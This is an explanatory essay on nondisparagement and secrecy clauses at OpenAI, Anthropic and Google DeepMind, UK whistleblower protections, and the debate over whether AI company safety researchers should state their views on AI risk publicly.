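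Altman also claimed that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity. This may well be true, and Vox did not report a case in which it had. But if threatening people's equity was enough to get them to sign, OpenAI had no need to take it, so the claim is little evidence of how much criticism the threat prevented. The claim would also be technically true even if OpenAI had blocked someone from selling their equity.

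Employees also had questions, and Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered some of them at a weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

### The release of former staff

In a memo to former employees on 23 May, seen by CNBC (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that they might have been told to sign a nondisparagement provision "in order to retain the Vested Units". OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not a person had signed. This apparently meant that Kokotajlo would keep his. The company also dropped the provision from its standard exit papers and said it was releasing former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

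A provision is mutual when the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI may have kept these agreements in force because the former employees wanted the company to remain bound, or because it wanted them to. Either way, the exception probably left some of the people who knew most still bound. Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released, guessed that it covered a small number of mostly senior people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

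The emails also differed in what they promised. In one, OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". In another, it wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". The second wording applied to the whole agreement, apparently including the secrecy clause, but it was a weaker promise because it did not end the former employee's duties, and OpenAI could change its mind after a new quarrel or under new managers. A court might hold OpenAI to its word anyway, but a nervous former employee would have to rely on the court doing so.

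Beth Barnes founded the evaluator METR after leaving OpenAI. OpenAI told her by email that it would release her from the nondisparagement provision in her general release, and that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed. She pointed out that the email's legal status was unclear, because the original agreement required any change to be made in a document signed by both sides.

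The 2017 employee wanted to announce the release, but noticed that under the secrecy clause they still could not acknowledge the obligation they had been released from. They wrote to OpenAI's personnel department and waited for permission before saying anything in public. They later accepted that people employed after 2019, whose emails were worded differently, might not have this problem.

OpenAI conceded less on the sale of units. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and added, "we don't expect that to change". Vox noted that the company had not promised to let its critics take part in future sales.

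### A list of former staff

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out who was still under an agreement. It compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, partly with data from the website AI Watch. It estimated that over 500 people may have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released.

They inferred the figure of 500 signatures from the number of former employees, reasoning that most had probably signed because so much money was at stake. Later corrections suggest treating the figure with some caution. The post originally named at least nine former employees who now held leading positions in AI policy or safety evaluation. Three of them replied that they had never signed, and a fourth, Barnes, said OpenAI had recently released her, so all four names were removed. At least three other former employees were not bound by an agreement either, because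 they had refused to sign one or OpenAI had never offered them one.

The writers worried most about former OpenAI staff who worked at government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, at the US standards agency and at private evaluators. Suppose one of them tested models from several companies and found that OpenAI's was the worst. If she had signed the exit agreement, she might fear that publishing the comparison would count as disparagement. If she softened it, she could not tell her readers that she had a conflict of interest. Even if the agreement never influenced her, readers would have only her word for that, and she was not allowed to raise the subject.

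Hilton thought the post exaggerated this danger, though he called OpenAI's use of the agreements "highly inappropriate". He argued that evaluators and officials usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan, and that several of those jobs required people to give up their equity. He also argued that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued anyone, and that some signers may not have noticed the clause. The writers took a separate promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's business relationships to forbid anything that might reduce the company's value, while Hilton thought it only stopped people from poaching staff and business partners. They added a note to the post recording his objection.

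His point about lawsuits is probably right, but it matters less than it seems to, because OpenAI could have penalized a critic without suing her by leaving her out of the next sale of units. Unlike a person under a concealed agreement, someone who keeps quiet to avoid seeming partisan can explain that to anyone who asks.

Barnes gave the most useful evidence, because she had signed the release and later evaluated AI models. She could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the nondisparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she had sold her equity the year before. She thought that having signed probably had some effect, mainly because she wanted companies to trust her to keep agreements. But she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a few trusted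 people. She blamed this less on the clause than on confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. This is one person's memory, and people do not always know what held them back, but if she is right, cancelling the nondisparagement clauses removed only a small part of the problem.

### What a failure to deny can show

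The post's title refers to warrant canaries. Some internet companies used to publish a statement that the government had never forced them to hand over customers' data. If the government later forced a company to do so and to keep it secret, the company could delete the statement, and attentive readers would infer what had happened. The post invited former OpenAI employees to make a similar statement that they were free to criticise the company. As more of them did so, the silence of the rest would look more suspicious.

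A former employee's silence is stronger evidence that they are still under an agreement when more of the people who have been released say so. For example, if OpenAI has released 80 of 100 former employees and 72 of them announce it, the 20 still under an agreement make up 71% of the 28 who remain silent. If only 4 announce it, 96 remain silent and 21% of them are still under an agreement, barely more than the 20% among all 100. In May 2024, five people had reported their release, out of a possible 500 or more, so any one person's silence was almost no evidence that they were still under an agreement.

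Hilton listed several innocent reasons why people had not announced that they were free to criticise OpenAI. Some were unsure of their legal position or still deciding what to say. Most did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise the company, so they did not think it worth mentioning that they could. The 2017 employee's worry about the secrecy clause is another reason.

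Asking people privately worked better. Piper said in the discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the agreements. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that OpenAI had freed them, and she saw no sign that it had singled them out. Many others confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not always receive it, but could get a release by asking.

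One commenter still found it alarming that people in policy and evaluation posts had not said publicly that they were free of such agreements, since an active one would seem to disqualify them. Another replied that calling someone's silence a serious breach of trust should require evidence that the person had said something bland about OpenAI while in a position of trust, despite knowing something bad that ordinary confidentiality did not stop her from mentioning. Nobody in the discussion offered such a case, but that is only slightly reassuring, because a concealed agreement would make one very hard to find.

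The method may also stop working if companies prepare for it. One commenter noted that a private contract can require people to speak as well as to keep silent, and that a future agreement might require signers to deny that it exists. A court might refuse to enforce such a term, but outsiders would still have reason to doubt denials as well as silence.

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune reported. They accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. The twelve included Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement, and Hilton, whom OpenAI had released from his.

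## Nondisparagement terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI got departing employees to sign nondisparagement agreements by threatening to take away shares they had already earned. Anthropic and Google DeepMind restricted criticism without such a threat. Anthropic paid some departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and forbade them to mention the agreement. Google DeepMind had British staff accept a lifetime ban on criticism when they joined. Both companies backed away from these terms after they became public, but people with old contracts still had reason to wonder whether the terms applied to them.

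### Six months' work and a cash payment

Neel Nanda, who studies what goes on inside AI models, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and later joined Google DeepMind. On leaving, he signed a separation agreement and received a cash payment. He had no shares that the company could threaten to take away, and he did not think the offer was underhand. Two years later he wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the agreement. He was not sure what he would do if he had the choice again.

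Under the agreement, neither Nanda nor Anthropic could make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true remark could break the agreement if it was disparaging. A second clause required both to keep secret "the terms and existence" of the agreement and the circumstances leading up to Nanda's departure. He could still blow the whistle under British law, report crimes to the police and report breaches of regulations to a regulator. The agreement made no exception for telling the public that he thought Anthropic was taking too much risk.

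Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement to Nanda and negotiated some changes. Nanda thought this unusual and generous, but it is less unusual in Britain than he supposed. Employees there generally cannot sign away employment claims without independent advice, and employers often pay for it. That rule may not have applied to Nanda, because the agreement called him a consultant. He did not ask the lawyer to challenge the ban on criticism or the secrecy requirement. Although he had a lawyer and no equity at stake, he gave up his freedom to criticise the company, perhaps because he had nothing in particular he wanted to say at the time.

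In mid-2024 Nanda asked Anthropic to release him from both clauses, and it did. He then wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say and was broadly a fan of the company. He had encouraged several friends to take safety jobs there and would consider going back. His main criticism was that Anthropic might be too willing to advance AI capabilities and intensify the race between companies, and that it underestimated the importance of publicly explaining its position on this.

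He mostly approved of the company but had a reservation about it. While the agreement was in force, he could safely publish only the approval. His account gives no sign that the agreement had hidden a scandal.

### The argument over "unclear"

Nanda spoke up because of a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. A few weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers, Habryka wrote that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign nondisparagement agreements that they could never mention.

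Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He wrote that it had included standard nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic now thought these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". He added that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against signers who wanted to raise safety concerns.

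Habryka objected to the word "unclear" because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention the ban. He said that, as far as he could tell, McCandlish's statement was "a straightforward lie". Nanda confirmed that his agreement had been very explicit, but he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic then replied that it was not denying that it had offered a confidential agreement, and that everyone could now talk about having signed one. Habryka still wanted the company to say outright that it had asked people to sign them.

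He was right about the wording, at least in Nanda's case, because a promise to keep an agreement's existence secret is hard to misread. But McCandlish may not have meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic may have used several versions of the agreement, and he could have been thinking of ones in which the secrecy clause did not obviously cover the nondisparagement term.

It is also unclear how many people signed, since McCandlish's statement gave no numbers. Habryka first read "by default in severance agreements" as meaning that the terms affected every former employee. Another participant replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, and that one employee who left Anthropic in mid-2023 said he had received no such offer. Habryka agreed and asked whether people who resigned also got these agreements.

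Others asked why Anthropic had not spoken sooner. The company began changing its contracts about two weeks after OpenAI's became a national controversy, but told the public only after Habryka raised the matter. Until then, outsiders comparing the two companies could easily have concluded that only OpenAI had used concealed agreements, and the former employees who knew otherwise had promised not to say so.

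### Whether such clauses are standard

A startup founder defended Anthropic in the same discussion. He had received template severance letters for his own company from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both banned disparagement and required confidentiality, as did the top three templates he found with a web search. He also got an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own model, that 70 to 80% of startups used a disparagement ban. Claude's estimate is weak evidence, but the templates are reasonable evidence that lawyers routinely include these terms.

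He argued that companies usually have ordinary reasons for wanting nondisparagement terms. People who lose their jobs may not fully understand why, and may describe what happened angrily in public. The company often can't respond without revealing confidential facts about other employees or inviting a lawsuit. The secrecy clause stops other employees from learning how much severance a colleague received and demanding the same. Those who want to criticise the company can refuse to sign and lose only a few weeks' or months' pay they had not yet earned, whereas people leaving OpenAI stood to lose equity they already had.

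This explains the ban on criticism better than it explains the concealment. A company that wants to hide the size of a payment only has to keep the amount secret. The law firm template that the founder quoted covers the "terms and contents" of the letter, but Nanda also had to hide that his agreement existed. The founder thought that permission to mention the ban would have been a very minor point for a departing employee to negotiate. If so, Anthropic could have offered that permission to everyone.

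Another participant asked how the clauses had got into the agreements. If a lawyer had put them in the first draft and no employee had objected, Anthropic had been careless. It would be worse if its leaders had asked for the clauses or insisted on them when someone objected. Nanda's case doesn't show which happened, because he never objected. McCandlish treated the terms as corporate boilerplate that didn't suit a company with Anthropic's mission.

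### What Anthropic has promised since

McCandlish said Anthropic would not enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns, but Nanda noticed that this left open whether it would enforce the ban against people who made other criticisms. Anthropic released Nanda from his whole agreement, which he took as a good sign, but he wrote that the company's position on other former employees was still unclear.

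In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised not to impose nondisparagement obligations that could discourage job candidates and current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised that no future nondisparagement clause would stop people from disclosing that the clause existed, which rules out concealed agreements like Nanda's.

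The commitment still allows Anthropic to ban other kinds of criticism, and people may disagree about what counts as a safety concern. If a former employee thinks Anthropic's lobbying weakened a safety law, they could reasonably call that a safety concern, while a company lawyer could call it a political complaint. Anthropic can also change the policy without anyone else's consent, and has revised it several times since 2024. A nervous former employee would therefore do better to get a personal release in writing, as Nanda did.

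McCandlish also mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the policy. An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that reports went to McCandlish by default, and that employees who did not trust him could write to the board, where their contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. After others questioned this, the employee agreed to suggest adding another board member as a contact. Reporting a problem this way might help fix it inside the company, but would not inform the public.

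### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff in Britain wanted the company to remove a contract term that banned them for life from criticising it in public. The newspaper had examined one contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. Dozens of them discussed it internally, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

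Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who used AI to route electricity more efficiently, stopped work in protest in April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI tools to Israel. She formally resigned on 20 October and told the BBC that she was ignoring a clause that banned her for life from criticising Google.

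A second researcher resigned the same month over the company's military work, and the two resignations led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the BBC found other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause covers.

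A Google executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, a spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the lifetime extension from its contracts for new hires, and added, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google did not change its existing contracts.

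Liguori's experience casts some doubt on how open the dialogue is, at least about military work. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a senior manager refused Liguori's request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. Liguori said that when she shared news articles about the project internally, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

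The concession also did not help current employees. Google promised not to enforce the clause against former staff, and it removed from new contracts only the part that extended the ban beyond employment, so new hires apparently still cannot criticise the company while they work there. Existing employees wanted the clause deleted from their contracts because they did not want to rely on Google's promise.

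Google may retroactively amend DeepMind employees' existing contracts. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that Google was looking to do so, though she quoted no announcement and gave no date or wording. DeepMind's 1,200 London employees were also about to vote on whether to have a union. A union could press for the change, but employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind thought a union could negotiate only about matters such as hours and holiday pay.

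### How a clause can deter without being enforceable

One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. It may instead have been boilerplate with no particular purpose. Either way, it could frighten employees who are thinking about speaking out, because they have to guess what the company would do.

Suppose Petra has left Halden's London office after signing a clause like DeepMind's. Her lawyer is sure she would win if Halden sued, but winning would cost her £80,000 in lost earnings and legal fees that she could not recover. She thinks there is a 5% chance that Halden would sue if she criticised it, so her expected loss is £4,000. She would accept a loss of up to £50,000 to reveal that managers had released a dangerous model, but only £1,000 to correct the flattering chart. She therefore reveals the release and says nothing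 about the chart.

If Halden then announces that it will not enforce the clause, and she lowers her estimate to 1%, her expected loss falls to £800 and she corrects the chart too. Google's statement could therefore have led to some real criticism, even though it changed nobody's contract. If Halden had never intended to sue, she would have kept quiet about the chart only because she mistakenly thought it might, and Halden would have had no reason to correct her.

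In an interview for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori similarly distinguished the limits people perceive from the real ones, and encouraged others to speak. But the danger had frightened her too. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". A company worth about $3.5 trillion can afford to bring a lawsuit it expects to lose, and most of its former engineers could not afford to defend themselves against it.

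She spoke anyway because she believed that Google was complicit in genocide, and told Ette Media that "basically no good can be done there". A colleague who thought that DeepMind was mostly doing good work but had rushed a safety test would have had much less reason to defy the same clause. If enough people like that stay quiet, the criticism that reaches the public will be harsher than what most critics inside the company think, and the company can more easily dismiss it as extreme.

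Some of Liguori's colleagues found the nondisparagement clause only when they checked their contracts after she resigned, so it probably had little influence on them before then. The publicity may have made them more cautious for a week or two, until Google told them it would not enforce the ban against former staff. No survey shows how many people the clause silenced, and the evidence is mainly what Liguori and a few anonymous employees told reporters.

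### What British law cancels

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a nondisparagement clause that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but the rest of the clause can remain in force. This exception applies whether the worker signed the agreement when she joined or in return for money when she left, and even if the agreement doesn't mention it. Nanda's agreement did mention it.

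A protected disclosure must convey information, so a bare opinion does not count. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal one of these. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which could matter to people who work on classified contracts.

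The conditions also depend on whom she tells. They are easiest to meet if she tells her employer, and somewhat stricter if she tells an official regulator. If she goes to a newspaper, she normally has to believe that the information is substantially true, act without seeking personal gain, and show that going public was reasonable. She must usually also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

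Petra would have a fair case if she complained to her managers first and then told a newspaper that Halden had knowingly released a dangerous model. Her case would be weaker if she revealed that Halden had skipped the outside testing it had promised. Breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal, so she would probably have to argue that skipping the tests had endangered someone. The flattering chart would probably not qualify.

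The same distinction applies to what Liguori and Nanda said. Liguori told Ette Media that Google's own staff and an outside consultancy had warned it that Project Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. The Act might protect that statement because it is information, but her remark that she was disgusted by Google is an opinion. Nanda's concern about competition between AI companies would probably not qualify either. As Radar Digital points out, the law does not automatically protect all public criticism, and it leaves out most of the milder criticism that these clauses discourage most effectively.

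### Signing on arrival and signing on departure

The companies' terms differed mainly in what people received for signing and whether they could talk about it.

| | Anthropic's severance agreements | Google DeepMind's British contracts |
|---|---|---|
| When people sign | On leaving | On joining |
| What they receive | Severance money | The job |
| Is the clause secret? | Yes in Nanda's case, until 2024 | Apparently not |
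| What the company has promised signers | They may say that they signed, and it will not enforce the ban against safety concerns | It will not enforce the ban against former staff |
| What would end the ban completely | A personal release, which Nanda obtained | A change to the contract, which staff were still seeking in November 2026 |

Anthropic also used nondisparagement terms in some employment contracts outside the United States, so the contrast between the two companies is slightly overstated. According to Steinhorn, Liguori looked into other frontier AI companies and found none with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. This suggests that Anthropic has not gone back to lifetime bans, though it could have a milder clause.

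An employee who signs nondisparagement terms when joining a company has to give up her right to criticise events that have not happened yet, while one who signs when leaving at least knows the company and has some idea of what she might want to say about it. Liguori knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023, and three years later it was one of her main reasons for leaving. To keep her right to criticise it, she would have had to turn down what she had considered a dream job.

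DeepMind's staff could discuss their clause with one another once they noticed it, and dozens did, but people who had signed Anthropic's concealed agreements could not safely ask whether anyone else had one. The practice became public only when Habryka, an outsider, disclosed it, and Nanda asked Anthropic to let him talk about it only after that.

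## Should safety researchers inside AI companies say publicly what they believe?

In 2025, Neel Nanda explained on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours why he still held back some of his views on AI risk in public. Anthropic had released him from his nondisparagement agreement a year earlier, and he was running a Google DeepMind team that studies why AI models do what they do. He disagreed with much of what people wanted him to say, and he thought speaking out could reduce his influence inside DeepMind. The company had nondisparagement terms in its British contracts, but Nanda did not give any contract as a reason.

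He was replying to a LessWrong post by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau. They addressed people who had joined an AI company to make it safer, but who thought the race between companies was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. They argued that these people should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. Bagiński and Buteau accepted that someone could prefer international coordination and still work inside a company to make the race slightly less dangerous. But they thought governments were unlikely to agree to coordinate if nobody knew how many people wanted them to.

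The post also asked safety staff to press their companies to allow such statements without retaliation, and to say publicly if those efforts failed. It urged everyone else in the field to praise those who joined a company and spoke out, and to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

Buteau condensed an argument he had had with many friends into one anonymous dialogue. The friend won't publicly endorse an international agreement for fear of losing face with colleagues. Buteau replies that it is more loyal to ask for rules that bind every company than to nag one's own company to accept burdens alone. The friend accepts this reasoning but still expects colleagues to react badly, and thinks speaking out might even lead to dismissal. The friend's silence is self-censorship, though the account comes from Buteau, who felt betrayed by it.

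### Nanda's reasons

Nanda thought a ban might be nice in theory, but that it was politically unrealistic and governments would probably implement it badly. If he were going to campaign for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also didn't think making AI safe was so hard that every plan short of a ban was doomed. Someone with these views who doesn't call for a ban isn't censoring himself, and Nanda asked readers to consider that he might disagree with calls for a ban before concluding that his job had corrupted him.

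Even if he had agreed, he wrote, a public statement would probably either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning about AI, and he doubted that a handful of safety researchers would add much while company heads were not asking for a halt. He would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of company employees would ask for all the companies, including their own, to be shut down. Many safety researchers sincerely opposed a ban, so policymakers would still see experts disagreeing.

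Nanda was not very worried about being fired, because a company that fired someone for speaking publicly would risk creating a martyr. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of departures from OpenAI and what some people saw as an attempted coup there. Petra, in the earlier examples, was saving her own goodwill for a larger dispute, while Nanda was also protecting his colleagues' goodwill, which he could damage without their consent.

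He thought safety staff would do better to argue inside the company, for instance by writing a memo or posting the most alarming real examples of AI behaviour in popular chat channels. He pointed out that most safety researchers have no public profile, so their colleagues wouldn't notice whether they had spoken publicly, but would notice a frank comment in a channel the whole company reads.

### Interviews as a repeated game

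Nanda described press access as a repeated game, in which an employee who causes a mess in one interview stops getting permission for others. He guessed that large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines. Being blunt even once is hard, because press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast, and its hosts want to keep interviewing the company's other staff. Speaking to the media without permission is much more serious than posting something provocative on social media.

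Suppose Petra stays at Halden and expects to give ten interviews. A careful interview does 2 units of good and a blunt one does 10, but Halden won't let her give any more interviews after a blunt one. Ten careful interviews do 20 units of good, twice as much as one blunt interview at the start. Saving the blunt interview for last would do even more good, but she doesn't know which interview will be her last, so she may never give the blunt one.

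Researchers can use jargon to make their statements harder to turn into hostile headlines. Nanda's example was saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center", though the jargon is also harder for the public to understand.

He thought audiences should always assume that someone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. But he admitted that people who watched his recent 80,000 Hours interview and thought he was fully speaking his mind might draw incorrect conclusions. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting. His comment is a clear first-hand description of selective speech by someone who tries to say only true things. His advice to audiences is sensible, but most people who watch an interview will never read a LessWrong comment explaining how to interpret it.

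### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had co-written a book on the dangers of superintelligence, thought Nanda underestimated this downside. He argued that policymakers are unsure whether the danger is real and look to people at the companies for signals. Many employees say there is a lot of risk, but few say that they would rather everyone stopped and that they are only taking part because others are. If they believe this, Soares thought, their silence is conspicuous, and several elected officials had told him so. Insiders who stay quiet because they expect the world not to act make action less likely.

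Soares was asking for less than Nanda sometimes assumed. He thought a researcher could spend an interview on technical work and mention in a friendly tone, before or after, that the whole situation is ridiculous and that stopping would be better. He agreed that a company could reasonably object to an employee who went on many podcasts to talk for two hours about how sick the industry was. But he thought it should tolerate a researcher who mentioned the danger in passing, since eminent scientists and heads of AI companies had already called the technology extremely dangerous.

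Nanda replied that someone who made even the passing remark would probably lose permission to do interviews, perhaps after a warning. He could imagine someone being fired only if they kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions. Soares answered that a researcher under such a rule would be helping to mislead the public. He said companies use safety research to justify continuing, and listeners hear a cheerful researcher describe promising methods without hearing that she thinks there is more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. He thought it would be much better to leave and say publicly that the rule was the reason.

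In Petra's case, Soares would dispute the value of a careful interview. If a careful interview leaves listeners believing scientists have the danger under control, it might do 1 unit of harm instead of 2 units of good. Ten careful interviews would then do 10 units of harm, and one blunt interview would be better even if Halden never let Petra speak again.

Nanda thought Soares read too much into a company's press rules, because press officers protect the company's image, while other people decide whether to adopt a safer training method or what to tell governments. An objection from the press office is therefore weak evidence about whether those people will listen. Senior managers could overrule the press office, but they are extremely busy, and staff need a good reason to bring them anything. Soares accepted that large companies are often inconsistent in this way, and suggested that a researcher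 who got a warning could use this by explaining why a remark about extinction differs from an ordinary political opinion and finding out whether senior managers agreed. Soares guessed that those managers would get involved if many alignment researchers were seriously considering leaving over the issue.

### What other insiders said

Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who writes as leogao, said it seemed "really bad" to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone. He wished companies could coordinate not to, and said he had been loud about this many times. Readers disagreed about how much his statement committed him to, even in a forum full of specialists. Nanda pointed out that someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it, while another participant thought it plainly implied support for stopping the race, even if that required substantial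 sacrifices.

A person who did capabilities work at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This person regularly said such things inside Anthropic and felt that doing so did them little harm, but would not expect the same at other companies.

The same employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way, but the employee didn't believe they did. This supports Bagiński and Buteau's point about common knowledge. If many people at several companies have privately reasoned the same way, each may be staying because the others are silent.

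At least two people disagreed with the post without wanting to silence anyone, and neither can fairly be counted as a silent supporter of a ban. One commenter opposed a ban or pause but supported Gao in speaking his mind, and thought OpenAI and other companies should have a culture in which employees felt free to do so. An OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades were tiny. The employee felt good about accelerating OpenAI's work and would happily support a preemptive ban on only the dangerous kind of superintelligence.

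A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher had once agreed with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. The researcher recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly while at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, but in hindsight often could not identify anything concrete worth fearing. The fear persisted even during a period when the researcher hardly cared about staying at OpenAI. The researcher suggested looking for statements that a company could not punish without acting unjustly, so that even being fired for one would tell the public something useful.

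### Pressure to say more

The post's third demand, scepticism towards people who kept quiet, was the most contentious. One participant called it a threat by proxy. A co-author replied that nobody is owed respect, and that thinking less of someone who takes all the pizza at a conference isn't a threat. Another commenter expected that if public statements became the norm, people would be pressured to express more extreme views than they hold.

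This worry is fair, because a researcher who calls for a ban to keep her friends is no better evidence of what experts think than one who keeps quiet to please her manager. Soares's passing remark avoids much of the problem if people make it only when they believe it. It would also be safer to expect researchers to say honestly where they disagree with their employers than to expect them to endorse a particular policy.

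Another reason for caution was that calling for a pause too early could use up political support that people might need later. A participant who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause raised this concern and now thought the letter had been premature. Someone replied that demanding a pause now is different from saying that coordination would be better than the race if it were possible. A politician can cite the second kind of statement for years, as people still cite a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

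### What evidence there is

The two sides disagree about whether public statements move policymakers. Soares cited his conversations with elected officials, but when Nanda asked to hear more about them, his next reply did not describe them. The former OpenAI researcher argued that years of quiet influence in Washington had mattered little once ChatGPT changed the debate, whereas a few principled people could achieve a lot by speaking honestly. Another participant objected, it seems rightly, that ChatGPT had changed minds because people could see what it did, which isn't evidence about whether brave statements work.

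They also disagree about how risky it is to speak publicly. The Anthropic employee's experience suggests that strong views do employees little harm inside at least one company, and the former OpenAI researcher's suggests that people overestimate the danger. But Nanda worked at Google and knew its managers, and the loss he feared would be hard to observe, because a manager who trusts the safety team slightly less may just stop asking for its opinion.

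It is even harder to judge what people achieve with the influence they protect. Nanda hoped to persuade engineers to use safer techniques and to help senior people make the right call when the stakes were high. Outsiders would rarely see either. Bagiński and Buteau asked readers how surprised they would be to find, years later, that they had gone along with the company and pushed less hard than they expected. A researcher could make the argument for protecting her influence more credible by writing down what she expects to change and by when.

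Nanda's argument works better for researchers who have no public audience than for those who do. Someone without an audience loses little by sharing her views only inside the company, and Soares agreed that trying to change a company's culture was probably even better for such people than speaking publicly. But someone who regularly gives interviews already shapes what the public believes. If she thinks the race is reckless but describes only promising research, she creates a false impression that a colleague who stays silent doesn't.

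### A letter with 1,200 signatures

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nanda signed and wrote that it was "obviously good" to have the option of changing pace.

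This does not disprove his estimate that fewer than 50 employees would ask for everyone to be shut down, because the letter asked only for the means to slow down later. But Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that some signers went further under their own names. Gao wrote that companies were in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

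Signing was probably not very risky. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. Of the five current employees who signed the critical open letter of 2024, four signed anonymously. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and some signers in 2026 may have wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to their employer. But the difference is consistent with people speaking more openly when their managers approve.

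Soares thought the letter was still "softpedaling". It began by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, it would look bad for its engineers to begin by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger wording, but thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing important signatures. People with quite different beliefs could sign it, and The Decoder found disagreements in the signatories' published comments.

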